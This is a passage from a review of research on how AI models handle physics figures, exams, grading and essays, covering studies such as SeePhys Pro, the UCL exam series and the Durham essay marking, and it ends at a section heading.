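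These percentages count only losses, meaning problems that the models solved in words but failed at Level 4. The models also solved some problems at Level 4 that they had failed in words, so the percentages don't show that pictures reduced GPT-5.4's overall performance by about a third. The published scores allow a rough count of both the losses and the gains.

| Model | Solved in words | Of these, lost at Level 4 | Failed in words but solved at Level 4 |
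|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 539 of 800 | about 190 | about 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 148 of 200 | 63 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 142 of 200 | 32 | 23 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 32 problems and gained 23, so much of its apparent loss may be ordinary variation between attempts. The figure may have helped with some of the gains, as it seems to have helped the students. Claude Opus 4.7's losses outnumber its gains by eight to one, which variation can't plausibly explain. GPT-5.4 is in between. It ran at a temperature of 1 and the other two at 0, so its answers should vary more.

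The experiment lacks a second attempt at Level 1. If GPT-5.4 solved, say, 85% of the problems it had already solved when given the same words again, the picture would account for only about 20 of the 35 percentage points it lost. Until someone runs that comparison, the overall drop from 67.4% to 53.0% is a safer measure of the picture's effect than the 64.8%.

### Whether training on pictures teaches a model to use them

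One possible remedy is to train models on more physics problems with figures, which Xiang and colleagues tried with two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes replies like the successful ones more likely. Another model selected the roughly 8,000 problems in the main physics training set because solving them seemed to require the figures.

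A control called blind training replaced every training figure with a black rectangle, so the model trained on problems that it mostly could not solve properly. The test afterwards used normal figures. If training works by teaching a model to read figures, the blind-trained model should do much worse.

It did slightly better. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

| | Level 1 | Level 4 | Loss in points |
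|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 |
| After normal training | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 |
| After blind training | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 |

Both kinds of training roughly doubled the scores, but neither reduced the loss when information moved from words into the picture. The loss in points grew, mainly because the scores were higher. The model lost 35% of its Level 1 score at Level 4 before training, 41% after normal training and 38% after blind training.

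Thousands of problems without their figures still show a model which formulas usually go with which wording and what a typical answer looks like, even though each problem may be unsolvable. To check whether the model was learning from such clues, Xiang and colleagues deleted increasing amounts of the text during blind training. On MathVerse, a mathematics benchmark with diagrams, the gain fell from about 27 points with a quarter of the text deleted to almost zero with all of it deleted. Learning the required answer format alone does not explain the improvement, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept getting better at mathematics after 90% of its replies already had the right format.

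The reward contributes to the problem because it depends only on the final answer. A reply that reaches the right number without using the figure gets the same reward as one based on reading the figure properly. Such replies are the same kind of false positive as in the inventory studies, but here they also affect the model's later behaviour.

The experiment mainly shows that a higher score on problems with figures does not prove that a model has become better at reading figures. It does not show that training on figures is useless, since Qwen3-VL-4B gained clearly more from normal training than from blind training on two other physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench. The models were also small and weak, and the results may not apply to the much larger ones from companies such as OpenAI and Google, which don't publish how they train them.

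### Failure to read and failure to reason

A model may do worse with a picture even when it has read the picture correctly. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models written questions without diagrams, either as text or as an image of the same text. To separate reading from reasoning, they also had models copy out the text in the image and then, in a fresh query, answer the question from their own copy.

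The largest gaps appeared on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Typed text | Image of the text | Its own copy of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |

Qwen3-VL-8B must have read the images well, since it could solve nearly all the problems from its own transcriptions. The difference was in the length of its replies, which averaged 617 characters for typed questions and 32 for images, so it was answering the images with almost no working. Sun and colleagues classified 5,245 wrong answers from all the models. Calculation errors made up a larger share with images (16.7%) than with text (11.1%), while the share of errors in knowledge or logic hardly changed, as one would expect if the models were skipping steps.

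They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer images of the problems with the solutions it had given when the same problems were typed. Its score on images rose from 31% to 93%. The training left the image encoder unchanged, so the encoder had evidently already been capturing the words.

GPT-5.2 showed no gap between words and pictures. It did much worse when working from its own copies than from the images, which suggests that copying can introduce errors. The finding therefore applies mostly to smaller open models.

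It is also unlikely to explain the main result of SeePhys Pro, where the prompt told the models to write out their reasoning before answering. The largest loss came at Level 3, where the question was still typed and only the values had moved into the figure. Xiang and colleagues also classified the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 by hand. When everything was in words, most errors were in the physics. As more information moved into the picture, misreadings of structures, numbers and text became more common.

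Sun and colleagues found that a handwriting font lowered accuracy more than any other style they tried. But when they had two models copy out the handwriting, the models got only 1–6% of the words wrong, and those mistakes did not predict which questions the models failed. Illegible words may therefore not explain all the points that Claude Opus 4.7 lost at Level 4.

Wang and colleagues classified 212 wrong answers that GPT-4o gave to mechanics problems with figures, but they had no category for misreading the figure. They attributed 62% of the errors to calculation and the rest to faulty logic, misunderstanding the problem or missing knowledge. A wrong number taken from a diagram would have had to be counted under one of these, so the study is weaker evidence against the importance of reading figures than it seems.

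### Visual errors on easy questions

The models in SeePhys Pro were no longer the newest by the end of 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. Its 544 questions are easy for people and cover everyday tasks such as counting mugs or reading a simple chart, with hardly any physics. In November 2026, the five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single attempt. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all the wrong answers, most often because a model misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects.

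Another AI model assigned these causes, though a second one produced almost the same share (72%). The percentage also depends on the choice of questions. More than half had images, and the designers kept only questions that at least one model failed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) used different visual tasks and a separate category for things a viewer has to infer because the picture does not show them. It attributed 53% of failures to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning.

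More reasoning helped little with the visual questions. Kelly and colleagues measured how reliably a model answers four variants of a question correctly, four times each. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on this measure from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks. Reasoning mode also did little to correct GPT-5.2's repeated failure on the drone and the boat.

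The best models have nonetheless narrowed the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90% on the visual tasks by the same strict standard and 98% on the mathematical ones, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62% and 83%. A teacher who needs a model to read figures should compare models on figures, because models with similar scores on text can differ widely on figures.

### Marking students' graphs

A model that marks homework has to read students' drawings, which may be messy or wrong. Zammel, Soares and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant*, using artificial answers to four exercises on motion graphs. One exercise is to draw a velocity–time graph of a car that drives forward, stops for a few seconds and then drives backward. Under the marking scheme, the line should start above zero (3 points), stay at zero for a while (4 points) and end below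 zero (3 points).

The researchers used an image generator to distort correct graphs, which produced 1,196 images for GPT-5.1 to mark. They also took correct graphs from other exercises and changed them step by step towards the right answer, which produced 6,000 images that GPT-6 Astra marked in September 2026.

In the most worrying result, GPT-5.1 gave 10 out of 10 to a distorted velocity graph. The line had broken into pieces and split into branches, so it did not show a single velocity at each moment, and the damaged axes no longer showed where zero was. GPT-5.1 still wrote that a flat section lay on the line *v* = 0. A flat section shows only that the velocity is constant, and without a visible zero nobody can tell whether the car has stopped. The model had a marking scheme that described a correct graph, and its comments matched the scheme better than they matched the image.

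GPT-5.1 gave the 300 distorted versions of this graph an average of 8.2 points, and at least 16 of them got fewer than 6. No physicist marked the same images, so it is unknown whether that average is too generous, and the study provides no error rate.

GPT-6 Astra did well at grading several graphs that were tidy but showed the wrong motion, making distinctions that students often miss. On a position graph that rose to a narrow peak and fell again, it gave no points for the stop, on the grounds that the car has to stay in one place for some time and not just turn round. On a velocity graph that stayed above zero throughout, it correctly read a flat section as steady forward motion and did not mistake a falling line for driving backward.

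GPT-6 Astra's partial marks were harder to justify. The scheme required, for example, a curvature greater than 0.05, but most of the graphs had no numbers on their axes. The model awarded 17%, 50% or 80% of the points for acceleration based on how much the line seemed to bend. Zammel and colleagues had intended the 0.05 only as a margin for shaky drawing but had not told the model this, so the instructions were partly at fault.

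The study can't establish that damaged drawings mislead a model while wrong physics does not, because the two kinds of images went to different models with different marking rules. There is one hint that the newer model has a similar weakness. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to discuss the 10 out of 10, it first criticised only the missing zero line, and it addressed the broken and branching curve after they had pointed it out.

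Zammel and colleagues recommend that teachers who check a model's marking look at the full marks as well as the low scores. Teachers usually check the low scores first because those are the ones students complain about.

### Drawing physics diagrams

Physics students also have to produce diagrams. *OmniPhys* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with 761 drawing problems, part of a benchmark of 15,246 problems from Chinese schools and universities. In one, a figure shows a ray of light from a point A passing through a convex lens. The student has to add a second ray from A and mark where the image of A forms. The easiest ray to add is one through the centre of the lens, because it continues in a straight line. The image lies where the two rays meet.

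Five image generators attempted the drawing tasks. Three physics graduate students scored each result as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0), and GPT-5.1 also scored them on the same scale.

| Image generator | Average from GPT-5.1 | Average from physicists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Nano Banana | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Doubao Seedream 4.0 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
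| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The drawings looked convincing but were mostly wrong. On the lens problem, Nano Banana and Seedream handled the focus of the lens incorrectly, and the other two systems shown added lines that did not belong. All five generators are older than the leading models of December 2026. They produced the pictures directly, but a language model can also draw by writing code that places each line at calculated coordinates. That method may suit ray diagrams better, but Chen and colleagues did not compare the two.

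GPT-5.1's scores were two and a half to five times as high as the physicists', so it greatly overrated ray diagrams and circuits as well as the broken velocity graph, to which it gave full marks. It ranked the five generators in nearly the same order as the physicists did, reversing only the top two, so its scores may be of some use for comparing image generators, but not for judging whether a particular diagram is right.

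The same benchmark includes another comparison of figures with words, on an especially hard tenth of its problems. GPT-5.2 gave a correct answer with flawless reasoning 2.8% of the time with the figure and 5.8% without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that some models treat figures as distracting noise, but the way they selected the problems could also explain the improvement. They chose these problems largely because five models, including GPT-5.2, did badly on them in the main test, which included the figures. A model tends to do better on problems selected for its own failures when it tries them again in a different form. Two of the other four models, GLM-4.6v and Qwen3-VL-Plus, also did better without the figure. Gemini 3 Pro was among the five too, but it did better with the figure, at 26% against 16%, which is the comparison's strongest evidence that a model was using the figures.

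## University exams and courses marked by physicists

University exams require written working, so a physicist marking them can give credit for a sound method that ends in a wrong number and refuse it for a lucky guess. This makes it easier to see where a model loses marks. However, most studies of this kind are small, and the markers usually knew they were marking AI.

### Early results, 2023–2024

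In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer gave ChatGPT the Force Concept Inventory, along with the coursework and first-semester final exam from a course he had taught at Michigan State University. In January 2023 it answered 14 of the 30 exam questions correctly, or 47%. Five of its wrong answers were due only to arithmetic errors, but five of its right answers came from flawed reasoning, so Kortemeyer estimated that marking by hand would have given about the same score, 46–50%.

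Arithmetic was the main problem in the homework too. Kortemeyer allowed ChatGPT five attempts at each of 76 problems, with hints in between, and it solved 55%. It made calculation errors on 25 of the 51 numerical problems and usually could not correct them even after he pointed them out. It did worst on special relativity (36%), where the formulas are full of square roots. The overall course mark combined exams, homework, in-class questions and programming:

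0.70 × 47 + 0.20 × 55 + 0.05 × 93 + 0.05 × 120 = 54.6%

The 120% for programming includes a bonus. The total was enough to pass the course but below the average grade a student needs to graduate.

Yeadon and Halliday (2023), in *Exploring Durham University Physics exams with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 593 questions from 42 exam papers, ranging from first-year to master's level. The academics who normally marked these exams marked the AI's answers. GPT-4 averaged 49.4% and GPT-3.5 38.6%, against a pass mark of 40%. GPT-4 scored well below the student average on most papers. Its marks showed no clear trend from one year of the degree to the next, which is surprising if the difficulty of the physics limited its performance.

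Yeadon and Halliday looked for words in the questions that correlated with low marks. "Sketch" had the strongest link, as one would expect of a model that could produce only text. "Calculate" was also linked to low marks and "explain" to high ones, but all these correlations were weak. GPT-4 lost some marks because it received each part of a question separately, without the figures or the earlier parts, so it could not always do what the question asked. It scored zero on 30% of its answers and averaged 65.6% on the rest.

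Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had the lowest of the early scores. In *Testing an LLM's performance on the Physics GRE*, Gupta (2023) gave it screenshots of a 100-question multiple-choice exam that US graduate schools use for admissions. Bard answered 98 questions and got 26 right. The exam deducts a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer, so its score was 26 − 72/4 = 8, which is in the bottom 2% of test-takers and well below the median of 44. Someone guessing at 98 questions with five options would get about 20 right on average, and 26 or more about 7% of the time, so Bard's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Gupta found that Bard invented explanations even for some of its correct answers, but did not separate errors caused by misreading the screenshots from errors in the physics.

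### A whole degree

In *Can ChatGPT pass a physics degree?*, Pimbblet and Morrell (2024) tested GPT-4 on all the exams and coursework of a three-year physics degree at the University of Hull. Between November 2023 and February 2024, they imitated a student determined to cheat. They reworded questions, split them into parts and described diagrams in words, but submitted GPT-4's answers unedited. They then marked the answers themselves against the official mark schemes.

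GPT-4 could not have earned the degree, because it failed the compulsory laboratory work and would have failed the oral exam on the final project. Without those requirements, and with the project counted as zero, GPT-4's marks average 65%, an upper second-class degree. One second-year module has a published mark of 57%, although its components add up to 75%. Correcting this raises the average to 66% but doesn't change the class of degree.

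It lost most of its exam marks on problems with several steps and on questions that depended on diagrams. Oddly, it did worst on the exams for beginners:

| Year of degree | GPT-4's marks on the four main written exams | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 36%, 38%, 42%, 62% | 45% |
| Second | 60%, 61%, 85%, 87% | 73% |
| Third | 58%, 82%, 83%, 86% | 77% |

The year of study an exam was set for did not reliably predict how well GPT-4 did on it. Pimbblet and Morrell suspect that some advanced topics have only a limited stock of standard questions, which may have been in GPT-4's training data. Several of the exams for later years also asked for descriptions, which GPT-4 wrote well, while the first-year mechanics exam had many multi-step calculations.

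AI did well at programming in both the Michigan course and the Hull degree, where GPT-4's main coding assignments earned 85–100%. GPT-4 scored lower under blind marking at Durham. In *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance*, Yeadon, Testrow and Peach (2024) mixed 50 students' submissions for a physics coding course with 50 that were wholly or partly AI-written, and had three people mark them without knowing which were which. Students averaged 91.9%. GPT-4 averaged 71.9% on assignments that the researchers changed as little as possible, and 81.1% after they rewrote the instructions to suit it. Blind marking may not be the only reason for the lower scores, because the Durham markers judged the quality of plots, which may be a stricter test than whether the code runs.

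### The Michigan exams again, with GPT-5

By September 2025, GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 with reasoning mode on, could answer most of the questions on two old final exams from the Michigan course. Kortemeyer (2025), in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, reports that it got 27 of 30 right on the first-semester exam and 25 of 30 on the second-semester exam.

Most of its errors were on circuit diagrams and on questions that students are supposed to answer by drawing light rays with a ruler and measuring where they meet. A model that cannot draw on the page has to estimate the positions from the image and calculate the rest. Geometrical optics was also the hardest of the four inventories in the mid-2025 comparison by Polverini and Gregorcic, probably for similar reasons.

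The scores of 47% in 2023 and about 87% in 2025 are not directly comparable. In 2023 Kortemeyer withheld the answer options so that ChatGPT could not guess, but in 2025 the questions were multiple-choice and he checked only the answers. One of the 60 questions contained no physics. Still, arithmetic was the main cause of lost marks in 2023 but was no longer among the main causes in 2025.

Kortemeyer also gave GPT-5 Thinking a problem that tempts students to put numbers into formulas too early. A 60 kg woman stands on a scale in a lift. The lift and scale have a mass of 815 kg, and the cable pulls upwards with a force *T* of 9,410 newtons. If *M* is the total mass and *m* the woman's mass, Newton's second law gives *T* = *M*(*g* + *a*) for everything together and *N* = *m*(*g* + *a*) for the woman, where *N* is the scale reading. Dividing one by the other gives

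*N* = *mT*/*M* = (60/875) × 9,410 = 645 newtons

Gravity cancels out, so with the same pull on the cable the scale would read the same on the Moon. Many students don't notice this and repeat the whole calculation. With a 12 kg toddler, the scale reads 137 newtons, because the total mass is smaller and the lift accelerates faster. Students tend to assume the reading would fall to a fifth, or 129 newtons. GPT-5 Thinking avoided both problems by deriving the general formula first. In 2023, ChatGPT inserted numbers at every step and carried its rounding errors forward.

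It also got 24 of 26 questions right on the test of motion graphs, on which ChatGPT had averaged 41.7% in October 2023. Both errors were on questions that require matching a graph to the graph of its integral.

### Three studies at University College London

The most detailed exam results come from Donaldson and colleagues, who ran three studies at University College London between October 2024 and January 2026. The first used 30 questions, ten each in classical mechanics, quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, worth 297 marks in total. In each subject, two questions asked for explanations and eight for calculations. The second study tested newer models on 18 of these questions. The third used 15 new questions that each depended on a diagram.

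The researchers submitted every question three times through the models' ordinary websites, using a new chat each time. They told the model to answer as a top physics student, work step by step and take account of the marks available. People then marked the solutions against a scheme. In the first study, they marked one solution in full and checked the other two for the key steps, but marked all three in full if anything had gone wrong. In the later studies, they went through every solution twice. A correct number reached through faulty steps earned no marks, so false positives inflated these scores less than they do on concept inventories.

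On all 30 questions, GPT-4o scored 85% in both mechanics and quantum mechanics but only 56% in electromagnetism. The table gives scores on the 18 questions that all ten models answered, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Model | Tested | Mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | late 2024 | 83.0% | 87.0% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | late 2024 | 85.5% | 91.0% | 75.5% |
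| o1 | late 2024 | 91.2% | 96.1% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | early 2025 | 94.3% | 96.6% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | early 2025 | 96.2% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| o3-mini-high | early 2025 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | late 2025 | 96.2% | 100% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | late 2025 | 100% | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | late 2025 | 98.7% | 100% | 98.0% |

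The three newest models scored 97–98% in electromagnetism. DeepSeek-V3 had already reached 97% on these questions in early 2025, which left little room for improvement (a ceiling effect), and its successor did no better. Out of 161 marks, GPT-5.1 lost fewer than two on average, and Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost three each. Gemini 2.5 Flash, built for speed and low cost, scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro in quantum mechanics, but this is weak evidence that it is better at the subject.

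When models score close to full marks, their results depend as much on the marking as on the physics. Models repeatedly lost marks on one electromagnetism question because their answers assumed without stating that light is an electromagnetic wave. Markers also disagree. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), three people at Durham marked answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions, mostly worth one or two marks each, and all three agreed on 77%. A gap of one or two marks between models is therefore no basis for choosing one over another.

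### The direction of an induced current

The early models repeatedly lost the same mark on one question. A long straight wire carries a current *I* downwards, and a square loop with sides of length *L* lies a distance *d* to its right. The solver has to find the magnetic flux through the loop, which measures how much of the wire's magnetic field passes through it. The loop then moves to the right at speed *v*, and the solver has to find the voltage this produces and whether the resulting current flows clockwise or anticlockwise.

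The wire's field at a distance *r* has the strength *μ*₀*I*/(2π*r*), where *μ*₀ is a constant. It is stronger at the near side of the loop than at the far side, and the voltage depends on the difference:

voltage = (*μ*₀*ILv*/2π) × [1/*d* − 1/(*d* + *L*)]

By the right-hand rule, if the thumb points down along the current in the wire, the fingers curl out of the page on the right of the wire, which is the direction of the field through the loop. This field weakens as the loop moves away. The induced current opposes the change by producing a field in the same direction, so it flows anticlockwise.

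Almost all the models in the first study did the calculations correctly but got the direction wrong, scoring 10 of the 11 marks in all three attempts. A model guessing between the two possible directions would have been right about half the time, so the error was evidently systematic, like GPT-5.2's repeated answer about the drone and the boat.

Donaldson and colleagues attribute the error to the difficulty of representing handedness in text. GPT-4o's trouble with the right-hand rule on the electricity-and-magnetism inventory supports this. It is also possible that the models answered a different version of the problem, since clockwise would be correct if the current in the wire flowed upwards. The marks alone don't show which explanation is correct. The late-2025 models sometimes got the direction right, but not reliably.

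### The misread circuit

The models lost far more marks on a circuit question, which shows a diagram and asks for the current through an ammeter and the energy that a 12-volt battery delivers in four seconds. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned only 12–15% of its 11 marks. They misread the diagram, putting junctions in the wrong places or resistors on the wrong branches, and so applied the correct laws to a different circuit.

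A simpler circuit shows how misplacing a junction changes the answers. Suppose a 12-volt battery powers two 6-ohm resistors on separate branches. Each resistor draws 2 amps, so the battery supplies 4 amps and delivers 12 × 4 × 4 = 192 joules in four seconds. If a model places both resistors on the same branch, it will calculate a current of 1 amp and an energy of 48 joules. Both answers are too low by a factor of four, even if every step after the misreading is correct.

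The circuit question was worth an eighth of the electromagnetism marks, so failing it lowered each of these models' scores on the full set by about 11 percentage points. Losing the induced-current mark lowered them by about one point. O3-mini-high was the first model to solve the circuit, though not every time. The question was not among the 18 that the researchers reused, so the rise in electromagnetism scores from GPT-4o's 56% to 97–98% is partly due to its removal. GPT-4o scored 58.5% on those 18 questions.

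The early models may not have been misreading a picture. Donaldson and colleagues describe the failure as one of visual reasoning, but they also call the first study a text-only environment and write that the models had to rely on text representations. If a model never received the diagram, it invented junctions by guessing at missing information, which is a different fault from poor visual reasoning.

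### Familiar versions of a problem

In some of the other errors, a model solved a more familiar problem than the one in the question. At Hull, GPT-4 answered a question about current in a plasma with the school version of Ohm's law, *V* = *IR*, when the question required the version that relates current density to electric field at a point, *J* = *σE*.

In London, early models made a similar mistake in special relativity. A particle with a rest energy of 10 GeV moves at 80% of the speed of light and decays into two photons, one forwards and one backwards. For an observer moving with the particle, each photon has an energy of 5 GeV. For an observer in the laboratory, the forward photon has

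*E* = *γ*(1 + *β*) × 5 = (5/3) × 1.8 × 5 = 15 GeV

where *β* is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light and *γ* = 1/√(1 − *β*²). The form of the transformation that textbooks usually print goes from the laboratory to the moving frame and has a minus sign in place of the plus. The models used that form, which gives 1.7 GeV for the forward photon. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that they defaulted to it because it is much more common in physics texts. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing common and rare versions of the same questions.

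The pattern also appeared with diagrams. In one of the 15 diagram questions, the task is to find the range of forces that keep a 25 kg box still on a slope. The drawing shows a horizontal force, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes treated it as parallel to the slope, which is the more usual arrangement. If the slope is 40° and the coefficient of friction is 0.2, the correct range is about 134–306 newtons, while the misreading gives 120–195 newtons. A student who knew how to solve such problems might miss the error without looking back at the arrow in the drawing.

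### How much the 15 diagram questions show

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro made almost no mistakes of this kind. The table shows the scores on the diagram set, from tests in November and December 2025.

| Model | Mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.5% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 90.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 95.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96.3% | 100% |

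The electromagnetism questions included a new version of the circuit problem. Gemini 3 Pro got full marks on it in all three attempts, while GPT-5.1 still made small mistakes about how the parts were connected. Donaldson and colleagues conclude from these results that "visual complexity is no longer a fundamental barrier to physical derivation".

Fifteen questions are too few to support such a broad claim. Gemini 3 Pro lost no marks on the ten questions in mechanics and electromagnetism, but by the Wilson method that Tufino and colleagues used, its failure rate on similar questions could still be as high as 28%. Asking each question three times doesn't help much, because a model that can read a diagram once will usually read it correctly every time.

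The choice of questions could also change the result substantially. On the textbook figure problems that Bralin and Rebello used, o4-mini's accuracy varied widely by chapter. It scored 88% on circuits, for example, but 59% on equilibrium. This variation shows that 15 questions can easily miss a model's weak areas, although it doesn't show how often GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro would fail, because o4-mini is older than the best models in London.

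The questions were probably not very demanding visually, either. GPT-4o got about 83% of the marks on them, although earlier in 2025 it had correctly answered only 49% of the concept inventory items that required an image. OpenAI may have improved GPT-4o in the meantime, as Donaldson and colleagues suggest, and partial credit would also have raised its score. But because GPT-4o already scores this high, the questions leave little room to measure how much newer models have improved.

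The diagrams described in the paper also follow common textbook conventions. They include a box on a slope, a circuit and several Feynman diagrams, which represent particle interactions with standard lines and symbols. In the Feynman questions, the models had to name missing particles and use conservation of charge and baryon number to decide which interactions were possible. Weeks later, Gemini 3 Pro failed most of its attempts at two of Tufino and colleagues' questions with less conventional drawings. Leading models from 2026 still scored lower on SeePhys Pro when information moved from the text to the pictures.

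The London results support the narrower claim that the best models of late 2025 could usually read a standard textbook diagram and use it in a multi-step solution. Donaldson and colleagues recommend checking how a model has interpreted a diagram before trusting its answer.

### When a model does the marking

The same researchers also tested whether the models could mark exam answers. They gave the models GPT-4o's solutions to the 18 questions and the official marking scheme, then compared the models' marks with the human ones.

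Most of the early models were far too generous to weak solutions. The newer ones did much better, and Gemini 3 Pro differed from the human marks by 7.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 ranked the solutions almost as well, but the line that best fits its marks is roughly

GPT-5.1's mark = 31 + 0.69 × human mark

On this line, a solution that a person gives no marks gets 31%, one given half marks gets 65%, and one given full marks gets full marks. Part of the overall improvement may come from a change in procedure. The early models marked three solutions at once, so the mark for the first may have influenced the other two, while the newer models marked one at a time.

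Handwriting caused the multimodal models little trouble. They made almost no errors in marking perfect handwritten solutions but had more difficulty with partly wrong ones. One such solution used 0.16 metres for a distance that the question gave as 0.15 metres. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a slip and gave 4 marks out of 5, while the human marker gave 1. Many physicists would probably agree with Gemini's mark, so not every disagreement with a human marker is the model's mistake.

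How accurately a model marks also depends on the answer key. Yeadon and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, mark answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had given to 771 Durham exam questions and to the school and textbook questions. Even without a solution to compare against, the models ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the human markers did. Their marks became more accurate when they were given correct solutions and less accurate when they were given false ones, because they tended to follow them. A teacher who gives a model a faulty answer key therefore can't count on it to notice, even if it could have solved the question itself.

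### What exams leave out

Yeadon (2026), in *When the Answer Is Free*, concludes that AI can now solve the vast majority of physics problems a typical student meets up to the end of a master's course. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, scores rose from 81% to 99% on questions from GCSE exams, which pupils in England take at 16, from 63% to 96% on A-level questions for 18-year-olds, and from 23% to 94% on questions from university textbooks.

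These figures don't fully support the claim, because they come from university textbook questions rather than master's exams. The textbooks in the related marking study by Yeadon and colleagues are introductory. The claim is still plausible, because in 2023 GPT-4 did no worse on Durham's master's-level papers than on papers from earlier in the degree, and the models tested in London scored higher on quantum mechanics than on electromagnetism. But difficulty does have some effect. In the study by Bralin and Rebello, o4-mini's accuracy fell by about six points from the textbook's easy problems to its medium ones, and by about four more on the hard ones. The second drop is uncertain because there were only about 90 hard problems.

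Most of these tests also leave out drawing. Yeadon and Halliday told the models not to attempt sketches, and Bralin and Rebello excluded problems that ask for a sketch or graph because the textbook has no answers for them.

The biggest omission is laboratory work. *Generative AI in Higher Education Laboratory Learning* (2026) describes it as combining concepts, methods and measurements to reach a defensible claim, which takes more than recalling definitions and applying formulas. At Hull, Pimbblet and Morrell gave GPT-4 zero for laboratory skills in the introductory module because it could not enter the laboratory, so the mark does not show whether a model could plan an experiment or interpret messy data. But in the same module GPT-4 earned 9 of the 10 marks for safety and risk assessment, and they found it good at handling measurement uncertainties. A student who did the experiments in person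 could therefore have used GPT-4 for much of the rest.

Advice to teachers has changed along with the scores. In 2023, Yeadon and Halliday suggested setting questions that were hard for AI, such as multipart problems, sketches and questions about graphics, though they expected this advice to date quickly. By 2026, Yeadon considered it unsafe to design an assessment around a calculation that AI supposedly can't do. Kortemeyer would no longer give credit for unsupervised online short-answer tests. Both recommend more laboratory work and having students explain their reasoning in person more often, such as at a whiteboard. Yeadon acknowledges that these methods take a lot of staff time.

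## Blind marking of physics essays

Pimbblet and Morrell knew that GPT-4 had written the work they marked at Hull, which could have pushed their marks up or down. Essays are especially open to this problem because markers have no answer key to limit their judgement. In two studies at Durham University, AI models completed a physics essay assignment, and in the second study the markers did not know which submissions came from students.

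### The assignment

The assignment belongs to Physics in Society, a Durham module on the history, philosophy and ethics of physics. Students have 48 hours to answer five open questions at home, in no more than 300 words each. One question is whether there was a scientific revolution in 17th-century Europe, and another is whether Thomas Kuhn or Karl Popper, two philosophers of science, describes physics more accurately.

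A marker reads the five essays together and gives the whole submission a mark out of 100 on each of five criteria: academic level, appreciation of the underlying physics, grasp of the material, how well the essays answer the questions, and style. The final mark is the average of the five. On the UK scale, 70% or more earns a First, the highest class, and 60–69% earns an upper second. Overall averages at UK universities are often around 65%.

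### Ten AI submissions in December 2022

In *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution* (2022), Yeadon, Inyang and colleagues generated 50 essays with davinci-003, an OpenAI model released within days of ChatGPT. They combined the essays into ten submissions, and five people marked each submission. The average mark was 71 ± 2%, the same as the module's usual average of 71 ± 5%.

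The researchers did not edit the essays, but varied the prompts to get different answers to the same question. When asked for the most important advance in natural philosophy between 1100 and 1400, the model usually gave the scientific method, so they named a medieval thinker such as Jean Buridan in the prompt. They acknowledge that a student would need to know some of the course to do this.

Yeadon and colleagues conclude that a typical AI submission would most likely get a First. The grade depends on the marker, because the five markers' averages ranged from 69% to 73%, and only one person normally marks a student's work in this module.

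The comparison with students is weak. All ten submissions were AI-written, and the paper does not mention any attempt to hide this from the markers. According to a summary on Durham University's website, *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution*, the markers were researchers from the group that ran the study. The 71 ± 5% comes from a list of module averages that the university released after a freedom of information request. Yeadon and colleagues treat the ±5 as the spread between individual students, but it may only be the variation in the module's average from year to year.

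Plagiarism checks by Turnitin and Grammarly matched 7% and 2% of the text to other sources, and the only passages they highlighted were the questions themselves. These checks look for copied text, so the low scores show that the wording was new but don't measure whether it looked human.

### Students against GPT-4

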